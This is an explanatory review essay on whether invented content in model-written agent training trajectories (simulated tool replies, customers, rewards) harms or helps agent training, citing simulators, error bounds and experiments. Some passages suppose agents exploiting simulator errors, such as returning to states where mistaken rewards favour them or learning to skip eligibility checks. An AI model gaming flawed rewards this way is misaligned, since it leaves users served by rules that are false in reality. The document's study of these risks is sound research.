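# Hallucinated content in model-written training trajectories: does it harm or help the trained agent?

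## How models write training trajectories and where invented content enters

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running terminal commands or changing an airline booking. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train agents on records of such work. Producing these records with real software costs money and takes a lot of engineering, so developers increasingly have another language model write some or all of their contents, including the customer's request, the booking system's replies and even the verdict on whether the agent succeeded. Much of this content corresponds to nothing real. Some researchers think agents learn the wrong lessons from it, while others think it does no harm or helps by adding variety.

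Part of the disagreement arises because "hallucinated content" covers many different things. A made-up confirmation that a payment went through is likely to change what the agent should do next, but a made-up street address isn't. Training also handles a made-up tool reply quite differently from a made-up reason in the agent's own thinking.

### Agents, trajectories and training

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, including the request, the agent's thoughts and actions, the observations, and the outcome. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as a tool result, a web page or an error message. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asks for a simple calculator in Python. The agent reasons that its main script will need an addition function from another file, calls a tool to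 read that file, and gets back a two-line function. It then calls a second tool to write the script and gets back an observation that 89 bytes were written to the new file. A language model made up the whole exchange, including the byte count, and no program wrote a file.

A hidden state normally underlies the observations. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, an action changes the environment's state according to a transition rule, the agent receives an observation that reveals part of the new state, and a reward function scores the result. For an airline, the state is the reservations database. The agent never sees the whole database and has to act on the conversation so far.

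Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. A stronger model usually supplies the trajectories, and training adjusts the weaker model so that the agent's recorded tokens (words or pieces of words) become more probable in the same context. In reinforcement learning (RL) the agent makes its own attempts, and training makes the behaviour in rewarded attempts more likely. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the agent on the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, then the attempt's advantage is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

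$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. If four of sixteen attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

### Three ways to produce an episode

The cheapest method is to have one model write everything in a single call. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Simia-SFT. Its prompt contains an example trajectory, the specifications of the available tools, the rules of the domain and the required format. GPT-5 or o4-mini then writes a complete new conversation, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies. The team produced 90,000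 new trajectories from about 5,000 seed trajectories in airline and retail customer service. A language model checks the seeds beforehand for completeness and logic. Afterwards, simple rules repair broken formatting and discard calls to tools that do not exist, but they cannot check whether a simulated reply agrees with an earlier one. Because the same model writes the agent's actions and the tools' replies, it can also shape an observation to suit the action it is about to write.

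Other teams put tighter limits on single-call writing. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a model that turns ordinary text into tool-use conversations, with an added check that every value in a tool call comes from the dialogue. Zeng and colleagues let a model write the story of how a programmer built a software project, but wherever the agent reads a file, they substitute the file's contents from a real repository. This is a form of grounding, which means tying generated content to something real: executed code, a database, retrieved records or actual files.

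In a second method, the agent writes its own thoughts and actions, and a separate language model simulates the environment and replies to each action. In the RL version of Simia, o4-mini writes each reply from the tool specifications, a reference trajectory and the conversation so far. At the end, it also reads the transcript and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The method's weakness is memory. Unless developers supply the environment's state separately, the simulator has to infer it from the transcript at every turn, including which bookings the agent has cancelled. A mistake in one reply also becomes part of the transcript that the simulator uses to write the next.

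In the third approach, a language model writes a program, and the program responds to the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by whether the model computes each change of state itself or writes code that does. One of its examples, EnvScaler, consists of 191 generated environments that other agents tested for errors. Another, AWM, places a small SQL database behind each of more than 1,000 environments, so that every tool call becomes a database query. When the agent cancels an order, a stored record changes, so the order stays cancelled.

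Executed code can still return invented content. In the airline part of Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, the tools are ordinary Python functions over a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. GPT-4 wrote the code that generated those entries, and the customers do not exist. With execution, all the replies come from a single stored state. Mistakes also become systematic, since a faulty rule in generated code would apply in every episode that reaches it.

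### What counts as a hallucination

People call most of this invented content "hallucination", but whether a claim counts as one depends on what it is judged against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true in the real world but false according to the passage. The paper's definition therefore starts with a reference world, which specifies what counts as true for the purpose at hand. It also requires stating which part of that world the model could see and how to settle conflicts between sources. Each claim in the model's output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

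*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark by an overlapping team, applies the definition to grid worlds, chess and computer terminals. In one example, an agent looks for a configuration file. It may answer correctly if it sees the full directory listing, make up a path if it sees only part of the listing, and make up a different path if it sees an outdated log. In all three cases, the answer can be judged right or wrong by comparing it with the file system.

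A simulated trajectory often has no such obvious reference, and its invented content can relate to the truth in three ways. First, it can contradict the outside world. For example, a simulated web page might list Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. An agent trained on that page could learn the falsehood.

Invented content can contradict the episode itself. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which simulators do this: making up a plausible but wrong change of state, returning a reply whose fields disagree with each other, and losing track of an earlier change. The benchmark compares each simulated step with the result of running the tool's real code, and scores the visible reply and the updated state separately. Separate scores matter because a simulator can return the right words ("your reservation is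 cancelled") while its record of the state is wrong. The agent has no sign of this silent state error when it happens.

A model can also invent a detail that the reference world leaves unspecified. If that world contains no birth date for a customer, a made-up one is neither true nor false, so it is not a hallucination under the definition above. Older work on summarisation made a similar distinction between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which the source cannot confirm. "Invented content" is a broader term for anything in a trajectory that a model made up and no real system produced, whether or not it is wrong or matters to the task.

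Developers choose how a simulator should handle missing information. Li and colleagues instruct the Simia simulator to generate reasonable results when a tool call has no counterpart in the reference trajectory. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, instead instructs its simulated customer to treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown and never to make up the result of a tool call.

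### Which parts of the record training touches

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a pipeline has to synthesise for a single trajectory: the goal, the tool definitions, the call, the observation, and a checker that verifies the result. If we add the agent's reasoning and count the tool definitions as part of the task, invented content can enter in five places: task, thought, action, observation and reward. Training treats these differently because of loss masking.

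Training works by reducing a number, the loss, that measures how poorly the model predicts certain tokens. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of that number. The model still reads them, but training does not push it to produce them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the loss for SFT on agent trajectories in a form that makes the choice visible:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|}$$

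Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions of tokens the agent wrote, including both thoughts and actions, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of positions of tokens the environment wrote. The term $p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $y_i$ given all the tokens before it. Standard practice sets $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the second sum. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens in their data, and this setting excludes them from the loss but keeps them in $y_{<i}$. The model is therefore not trained to predict an invented address in an observation, but it still learns to predict the next action from a context that includes that address.

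| Where the invention sits | Example | Under SFT | Under RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A customer and a request that never existed | Read, not a target | Read, not a target |
| Thought | A reason that cites a rule the airline does not have | Trained to produce | The agent's own; reward decides whether it becomes more likely |
| Action | A tool call with a made-up travel date | Trained to produce | As for thoughts |
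| Observation | A simulated customer record | Read, not a target | Read, not a target |
| Reward | A verdict of success on a failed task | No direct role; may decide which trajectories to keep | Sets the size and direction of the update |

Invented content enters an agent trained by SFT most directly through thoughts and actions, because these are the tokens the agent is trained to reproduce. *SimCRAFT* (2026) gives an example from satellite imagery, where analysts routinely leave out the time window, the sensor or the area they want. If the agent in the training data fills the gap with a hallucinated default instead of asking, the trained model learns to do the same. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an action hallucinated when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history or the current observation, and they distinguish it from a merely bad choice. Clicking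 a button that is not on the page is a hallucinated action. A real page would return an error, but a simulator might respond as if the button existed, and the transcript would then show the click working.

The same masking rule applies in RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, warns that without the mask, the agent is trained on a search engine's output as though that output were its own choice. The mask cannot correct a wrong reward, however, because the reward multiplies the loss on everything the agent wrote. In the earlier example of sixteen attempts, four of them successful, if the simulator wrongly passes one of the failures, that attempt's advantage moves from −0.58 to about +1.48. Training then encourages the behaviour it would have discouraged, even if the transcript contains no false sentences.

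SFT usually masks observations, but Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 so that the model also learns to predict what the terminal will print. They found that this could give later RL a better starting point. With simulated observations, the same setting would train the agent to reproduce whatever the simulator invented, word for word. Whether the usual mask is enough to keep an agent from absorbing that content has to be tested separately.

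### One invented customer record

Li and colleagues give an example of a simulated reply that illustrates most of these distinctions. An agent in an airline task calls a tool named get_user_details for the customer nina_cho_7712. The reference trajectory contains no such call, so the simulator has no result to copy. Its reasoning uses the airline's policy and reservation details already in the conversation, and states that other fields "can be filled with plausible data". The reply contains an email address, a home address (123 Main St, New York), a date of birth (22 March 1990), a credit card, a reservation number and a membership level, "regular".

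The home address is an incidental detail, meaning an invented detail that does not change which action is right, because no rule in the airline policy of *τ²-Bench* depends on where a customer lives. The date of birth is also incidental if Nina wants to change a flight or add a suitcase.

Membership level in the simulated record, however, changes the correct baggage charge. Under the policy, a regular member flying economy may check one bag free, a silver member two and a gold member three, and every further bag costs $50. If Nina books an economy seat with three bags, she owes $100 as a regular member, $50 as a silver member and nothing as a gold member. Yao and colleagues explain that the booking tool does not enforce the allowance, and the agent has to enter the number of paid bags itself. Their reward compares the final database with the single correct outcome, so a wrong number means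 failure. Compensation also depends on membership level. If the airline cancels an economy flight and the customer complains, a silver member can receive a $100 certificate per passenger, while a regular member without travel insurance gets nothing.

A consequential error is an invented detail that changes which action is right or whether the task counts as solved. Whether a detail is consequential depends more on the task than on which data field it fills. A booking requires each passenger's date of birth, so an invented one becomes consequential as soon as the agent copies it into a reservation. In the retail version of the benchmark, an agent can identify a customer by name and zip code, so the address matters a great deal.

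Whether invented content is false also depends on the reference it is checked against. Suppose a real airline's database listed Nina as a silver member. "Regular" would then be false, and an agent that charged her $100 would have overcharged her by $50. But the agent would still have applied the policy correctly to the record it was given, and the rule it practised (a regular member in economy gets one free bag) would still match the policy. The harm to training is easier to see when the conflict is inside the episode. If the model that wrote the trajectory contradicted its own record and charged Nina as a silver member, SFT would train the agent to misapply the rule. If a simulator acting as judge in RL made the same error, the agent would lose its reward even though it had charged the right amount.

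## The case that invented content corrupts learning

Critics of simulated training worlds object mainly to replies that misstate what an action did, and rarely to made-up customers, because an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu and colleagues point out that simulation assumes a language model can reproduce an environment's feedback accurately enough to train on, an assumption that has had "surprisingly little scrutiny". If it can't, they write, agents "optimize against corrupted reward signals". They say the errors arise because a language model generates plausible text, while a booking system applies exact rules to a stored record. However, they did not train agents to measure the harm. In their practical test, the number of generated environments that passed a quality check rose from 191 to 204 with their improved simulator.

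Two surveys share the concern. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li et al.) describes simulators whose replies diverge from any real environment as agents explore. *Agentic Environment Engineering* (Li et al.) weighs the reliability of rule-based environments against the endless variety that neural networks can generate, and notes that few researchers have studied how to evaluate fidelity. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), which introduced AWM and its code-backed environments, goes further. It calls simulation by language models unreliable because of hallucination, and inefficient because every step may need another model call.

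The case that invented content corrupts learning rests on three mechanisms. The agent may learn the best behaviour for a world that does not exist. Small errors may accumulate over a long episode. Errors that always point the same way may teach the agent a false rule, which more data only strengthens.

### The best policy for the wrong world

A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions given what it has seen so far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

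$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ is its score in the simulator and $\psi_r$ its score on the same measure in the real environment. They trace the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions work, how the state changes and what earns reward. State changes provide a simple example. Agents trained under idealised conditions expect every tool call to succeed at once, whereas real services time out or return half a reply. An agent that has never met a timeout has had no reason to learn to check whether a booking went through before submitting it again.

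Training can also widen the gap by selecting behaviours that the simulator overrates. RL favours whatever scores well in the simulator, and the reward does not distinguish good behaviours from overrated ones. Even a simulator that is right on average will overrate some behaviours, and a search for the highest score tends to find them.

Something similar happens when agents plan. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent played games both in the real game engine and inside a language model that predicted the results of its orders. When plans made inside the model were replayed in the engine, they succeeded far less often than plans made in the engine. The agent was not trained on the simulated results, so the experiment supports the selection argument but doesn't show that an agent would retain the mistakes.

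### How errors accumulate over an episode

How large can the gap become? Take one fixed policy and run it for $T$ steps in both worlds. At each step, let $P$ be the real probability distribution over what happens next and $\hat P$ the simulator's. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P(x) - \hat P(x)\right|,$$

which equals the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Each $x$ has to include the updated hidden state as well as the visible reply, or a silent state error would count as no error at all.

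Suppose this distance is at most $e$ at every step, whatever the history. The two distributions then overlap by at least $1-e$, so if we run the worlds side by side and match their random draws as closely as possible, they produce the same result at a given step with probability at least $1-e$. As long as the results match, the agent sees the same history in both worlds and chooses its actions in the same way. The two runs therefore stay identical for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$, and identical runs have the same true outcome.

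Now let the simulator's verdict on success be wrong with probability at most $r$. If $S(\pi)$ is the policy's real success rate and $\hat S(\pi)$ the rate the simulator reports, then

$$\left|\hat S(\pi) - S(\pi)\right| \le 1-(1-e)^T + r \le Te + r.$$

With $e = 0.02$, $T = 20$ and perfect verdicts, the simple form $Te$ limits the gap to 0.40, and the tighter form limits it to $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. An agent that succeeds in 80% of simulated episodes could therefore succeed in only 47% of real ones, even though the simulator was within two percentage points at every step. Wrong verdicts in up to 5% of episodes would raise the tighter limit to 0.38. With perfect verdicts, $e$ would have to be about 0.005 to guarantee a gap of no more than 0.10 over 20 steps.

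The result comes from the simulation lemma in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). In their setting, an agent explores an unknown environment, estimates its transition probabilities and rewards, and plans with those estimates. The lemma gives the accuracy the estimates need for a policy to earn nearly the same return in the estimated and real environments. The original version compares transition probabilities one by one, and the accuracy it requires grows with the number of states, so it is useless for text, where almost every transcript is a new state. Later versions compare whole distributions, which removes the dependence on the number of states.

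The overlap argument comes from Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). Earlier proofs in effect added another $e$ of misplaced probability at each step, without limit. At 50 steps and $e = 0.02$, the simple bound reaches 1.00, which rules nothing out, while the tighter bound gives 0.64. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as evidence that better analysis will not remove the dependence on episode length, and concludes that improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

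A trained agent raises a further problem, because training chooses the policy using the simulator's scores. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the real world and $\hat\pi$ the best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr split the real loss from using $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$S(\pi^*) - S(\hat\pi) = \left[S(\pi^*) - \hat S(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat S(\pi^*) - \hat S(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[\hat S(\hat\pi) - S(\hat\pi)\right].$$

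The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest simulated score. The simulated score may be too low for the truly best policy by the full bound and too high for $\hat\pi$ by the same amount, so the loss can be as much as twice the bound, or 0.66 in the 20-step example.

All of these numbers are upper bounds, which some environments reach. Lobel and Parr use an environment like the following to prove that their bound cannot be improved. In the real world, the agent stays in a good state and always succeeds. In the simulator, each step carries a 2% chance of falling into a dead end where the task can no longer be completed. After 20 steps, the success rate is 67% in the simulator and 100% in the real world. Errors in ordinary tasks are often easier to recover from, because an agent that receives an odd reply can query the record again. Even a large gap doesn't change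 which policy is best if the simulator lowers every policy's score by the same amount.

The bound also treats incidental details the same as consequential errors. Suppose the real database lists one street address for Nina Cho and the simulator makes up another. The two replies never match, so the distance at that step is close to 1 and the bound allows any gap, even though the address has no effect on her baggage charge. Defenders of simulation use this point to argue that only errors that change the value of the agent's choices matter. The formula supports the critics' case by showing how small consequential errors could ruin a long episode, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

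### Errors that point the same way

The bound depends on the size of the errors and ignores their direction. Consider an airline that refuses refunds on ineligible tickets, and suppose one request in ten is ineligible. One simulator gives the wrong answer at random in 10% of cases. Another approves everything. Both are wrong about 10% of requests overall:

| Environment | Eligible requests approved | Ineligible requests approved | Wrong answers overall |
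|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 100% | 0% | None |
| Simulator with random errors | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Simulator that always approves | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An agent trained with the first simulator can still learn that eligibility matters, because ineligible requests fail nine times out of ten. The noise slows learning, but its effect shrinks with more attempts. After 100 ineligible requests, the observed approval rate would typically be within about three percentage points of 10%, and after 10,000, within about 0.3. With the simulator that always approves, checking eligibility never changes the result. If the check takes an extra step, the agent may well learn to skip it.

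More data makes this worse, because it gives the agent stronger evidence for a rule that is false in the real system. After 100 ineligible requests without a refusal, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3% by ordinary statistical standards. After 10,000, the limit is about 0.03%. SFT has the same weakness if the recorded agent skips the check and the simulator approves the refund anyway, since the trained agent learns to skip the check too.

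No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a simulator that approves every refund, but simulators in related settings do tend to predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026) tests video models that predict the results of a robot's movements. In one recorded attempt, the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model's video shows a successful lift with no visual flaws. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. A language model trained mostly on text about successful tool calls could develop the same bias, though *MiraBench* does not test that.

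Simulated users can also be too agreeable. Li and colleagues report on a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 human participants. Many of the simulated users were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode" for the agent. *OmniSimulator* (2026) describes a related bias in models that predict users' behaviour: they predict positive actions far more often than real users take them. Many of the errors came from this bias rather than from misunderstanding the content. Further training reduced the bias substantially, so it is not a permanent feature of language-model simulators.

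Executed code can also be wrong in the same way every time. Wang and colleagues had two language models look for bugs in a sample of 100 of their own environments. The models found bugs in 74% and 83% of the environments, and judged that 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks could not be completed because of them. The team warns that blocked tasks give agents "systematically incorrect negative signals". Under GRPO, however, if all sixteen attempts at a blocked task score zero, their scores equal the group's mean and their advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing and the computation is wasted. A blocked task does harm when some attempts still score, for example by earning the 0.1 that AWM awards for partial completion. Training then favours whatever those attempts did, even if another attempt took the steps that a working system would have rewarded.

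### States the simulator does not know

So far $e$ has been a fixed number, but a simulator is more accurate in some situations than in others. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states a policy visits in the simulator. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst error everywhere. It also means that the relevant error changes as RL changes the agent's behaviour.

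Early in training, an agent might look up a reservation, read the airline's policy and cancel a flight, all of which resemble the simulator's examples. Later it may try to combine two partly used tickets or call tools in an order that no example contains. The simulator still replies, and the reply may not show that its content is invented. Li and colleagues call this "hallucination drift". *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the simulation lemma that captures the problem. Its bound has one term for the simulator's error on the data used to build it, and another for how far the current policy has moved from the policy that collected those data. Measuring the simulator's accuracy once, before training, covers only the first term.

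The effect can be large even if most steps remain familiar. Suppose $e$ is 0.02 in familiar states and 0.20 in unfamiliar ones, and training leads the agent to spend 5 of its 20 steps in unfamiliar states. The two worlds then stay identical with probability at least $0.98^{15} \times 0.80^{5} \approx 0.24$, so the possible gap rises from 0.33 to 0.76. If the simulator's errors in unfamiliar states happen to favor the agent, the agent also has an incentive to return to those states.

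Kearns and Singh's algorithm does not rely on its model in unfamiliar states. It treats a state as known only after the agent has tried every action in it many times. In the model used for planning, every move to an unknown state leads to a single dead end with no reward. A plan therefore gets no reward in the model for results that the agent has no evidence for, and its total reward there is approximately a lower limit on its reward in reality. To explore, the algorithm makes a separate plan to reach unknown states and tries it in the real environment. By contrast, the language-model simulator in Simia fills such gaps with plausible results.

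Li and colleagues describe partial remedies for language-model simulators. Developers can store the state in a database, restrict what the simulator may output, or keep updating the simulator as the agent changes. The first two give up some of the freedom that makes simulation attractive, and there is little evidence for the third outside web browsing. Li and colleagues consider it an open question how to keep a free-form simulator faithful while an agent explores.

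### The evidence from code-backed environments

Wang and colleagues tested the database remedy directly. They used RL to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, either in AWM's code-backed environments or with GPT-5 simulating the environment, using the same tasks and tools. They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that neither kind of training had targeted. The code-backed agents had the higher overall score in all nine comparisons, and in four of them the simulator-trained agent scored lower than it had before training. On BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 before training, 52.5 after training with the simulator and 65.9 after training with AWM.

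The team attributes the advantage to consistent state changes, but another of their experiments suggests that much of it comes from better verdicts by the judge. AWM normally gives its judge a report of how the database changed during the attempt. When the judge had only the transcript, agents trained in the same code-backed environments had no consistent advantage on BFCLv3 over agents trained on the simulator's invented replies. From the smallest model to the largest, the code-trained agents scored 51.9, 55.5 and 65.4, and the simulator-trained agents scored 55.5, 52.5 and 67.7.

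## The case that invented content is harmless or useful

Defenders of simulated training worlds accept that simulators make mistakes, but deny that an agent needs a faithful copy of real software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built a simulator called DreamGym on this premise. They argue that training instead needs interaction that is "sufficiently diverse, informative, and causally grounded". "Causally grounded" means observations follow from the agent's actions. If the agent adds a shirt to its basket, the next page must show it there, even if no shop sells that shirt.

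DreamGym's simulator is a language model with 8 billion parameters. At each step it reads the task, the episode so far and a few similar steps from earlier episodes. It then reasons about what the agent's action would do and writes the next page and the reward. Chen and colleagues first trained it on real trajectories, including 1,600 human demonstrations for the online-shopping benchmark WebShop. DreamGym therefore uses more real experience than Simia, whose simulator is a general-purpose model with one reference trajectory in its prompt, so DreamGym's successes are weaker evidence of what happens when a model invents freely.

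The case that invented content is harmless or useful rests on four arguments. Many invented details don't affect which action is right. If those details vary at random, the agent may learn to ignore them. A simulator can create situations that are missing from records of real work, and its feedback may be easier to learn from than real software's feedback.

### Details that don't affect the right action

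Under the error bound in the previous section, a made-up street address for Nina Cho counts as a complete failure of the simulator. A more suitable test comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In RL, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Bellman operator performs one step of this calculation:

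$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right].$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is a function that assigns a value to every state. A simulator has its own rewards and next states, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The simulator is value equivalent to the real environment if $\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$ for every policy and value function in a chosen set. Only the expected reward and the expected value of the next state have to match, so a simulator could put the wrong address in every customer record and still be value equivalent.

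Value equivalence is stricter than requiring a simulator to rank actions as the real environment does, though people sometimes describe it that way. A simulator that halves every reward ranks all actions correctly but is not value equivalent. Correct ranking is enough for choosing the best action, so some simulators that are not value equivalent would still train good agents.

Many different simulators can be value equivalent to the same environment. Grimm and colleagues show that if a simulator has to match $k$ independent value functions for $m$ independent policies, the set of acceptable simulators has at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In an environment with 100 states and five actions, specifying where every action leads takes 49,500 independent numbers. With ten value functions and five policies, up to 45,000 dimensions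 remain free, but with 100 value functions and the same five policies, none do, and the simulator must be an exact copy of the environment.

The argument weakens as the agent takes on more kinds of tasks, because each one adds value functions that the simulator has to get right. Nina Cho's address, for example, becomes relevant once the agent also handles retail orders. A developer who wants a general-purpose agent can therefore treat fewer details as incidental than one who wants an agent for a single airline.

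Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a simulator to real transitions, can miss a value-equivalent simulator even when one is available. Maximum likelihood gives as much credit for a correct address as for a correct membership level, so a simulator that reproduces more of the real text is not necessarily better for training.

### DreamGym's guarantee

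Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves in the real environment after an RL update inside the simulator. Let $\pi$ be the agent before the update, $\pi'$ the agent after it, and $J$ the expected discounted reward in the real environment. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; G \;-\; \frac{4\gamma V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta \;-\; 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right).$$

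The first term, $G$, is the estimated gain inside the simulator. It scores the new agent's actions in the states that the old agent tended to visit. The second term subtracts a penalty because the new agent will visit somewhat different states. In this penalty, $\delta$ is the most that the update may change the agent's behaviour in any state, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible value when no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$.

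The last term covers the simulator's errors. In it, $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the simulated rewards, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions. As in Lobel and Parr's argument, the factor of two arises because the simulator can be wrong about both agents.

Even small errors make the guarantee empty. With $\gamma = 0.95$ (roughly a 20-step horizon), $R_{\max} = 1$, perfect rewards and $\varepsilon_P = 0.02$, the last term is 30.4, while the highest total reward any agent could get is 20. DreamGym's tasks give a single reward of at most 1 at the end, so a tighter calculation is possible. A 2% chance of a wrong next state can then change each agent's return over the episode by at most 0.38, or 0.76 for the two together. The simulated gain would still have to exceed 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the theorem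 to guarantee any real improvement.

The theorem also takes the worst error over all states and actions, including those the agent rarely meets. If the simulator always marks one kind of failed task as a success, $\varepsilon_R$ is 1 however rare that failure is. Chen and colleagues state that both $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ can be very small in practice, even with little training data. But their direct assessment of the simulator used GPT-4o to grade 100 trajectories from 0 to 2 on qualities such as consistency and hallucination, and those grades do not estimate either error. The limit on $\delta$ is also idealised, since the RL algorithms they use discourage large changes but don't prevent them.

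The DreamGym paper interprets the theorem as showing that a simulator need not copy the raw state of the real environment. The theorem only partly supports this. DreamGym writes a short list of page elements in place of raw HTML, and the theorem compares the real and simulated environments after reducing both to such lists, so omitting HTML tags adds no error. An invented address in the list still counts in full towards $\varepsilon_P$.

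The proof contains a better version of the argument one step earlier. Before total variation enters, the error for an agent $\pi$ depends on

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[V^\pi(S')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[V^\pi(S')\right]\right|,$$

the difference between the agent's expected future reward under the real transitions $P$ and under the simulated ones $\hat P$. An invented address adds nothing to this difference if the agent does equally well whatever the address is. That condition concerns the agent as well as the task. An agent that has somehow learned to offer refunds only to customers in New York will fail it, although the airline's rules never mention New York.

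### Random variation and what the agent ignores

Roboticists use a method called domain randomisation to prevent this kind of false dependence. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to find an object on a table from a single camera image. All the robot scenes in training came from a simulator and looked nothing like a real laboratory. The simulator gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern, and varied the lights, the camera position and the clutter on the table. In real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot guided by it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

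The amount and kind of variation mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped significantly when the team used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving clutter out of the training images raised the average error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

Tobin and colleagues randomised only what the network was supposed to ignore. The objects had their true sizes and shapes, the table had a fixed height, and each training image was labelled with the object's exact position. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that developers usually begin by building a simulator and calibrating it to be close to the real system, so that the random variations will cover the real system too. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn well from a simulator that gets the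 consequences of actions wrong.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the condition formally. An observation $o(x,e)$ combines relevant properties $x$, such as an object's position, with irrelevant ones $e$, such as its texture, and the two vary independently. If the right answer $y$ is also independent of $e$, training on many values of $e$ pushes the network towards predictions that don't depend on $e$.

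A random number generator satisfies this condition, but a language model may not, because it writes the relevant and irrelevant fields of a customer record together, often with the task in its context. Suppose half of all refund requests are eligible, and the simulator describes the customer as "loyal" in 90% of eligible cases and 10% of ineligible ones. An agent could decide 90% of simulated cases correctly from that word alone. If real records use the word equally often in both groups, the same agent would be right half the time. Developers could avoid the problem by choosing names, addresses and descriptions at random before the model writes the rest.

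Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested how irrelevant text affects language-model agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by RL in one environment and tested it in others. In half of the training episodes, they added harmless details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor in a kitchen showing a shopping page, but kept the tasks, rules and rewards the same. When the model had already had some supervised training, the additions raised the combined success rate in unfamiliar environments by a relative 7.0% for agents trained on household tasks, 33.4% for those trained on shopping and 5.7% for those trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The shopping agents' success rate on household tasks, for example, rose from 17.0% to 25.8%.

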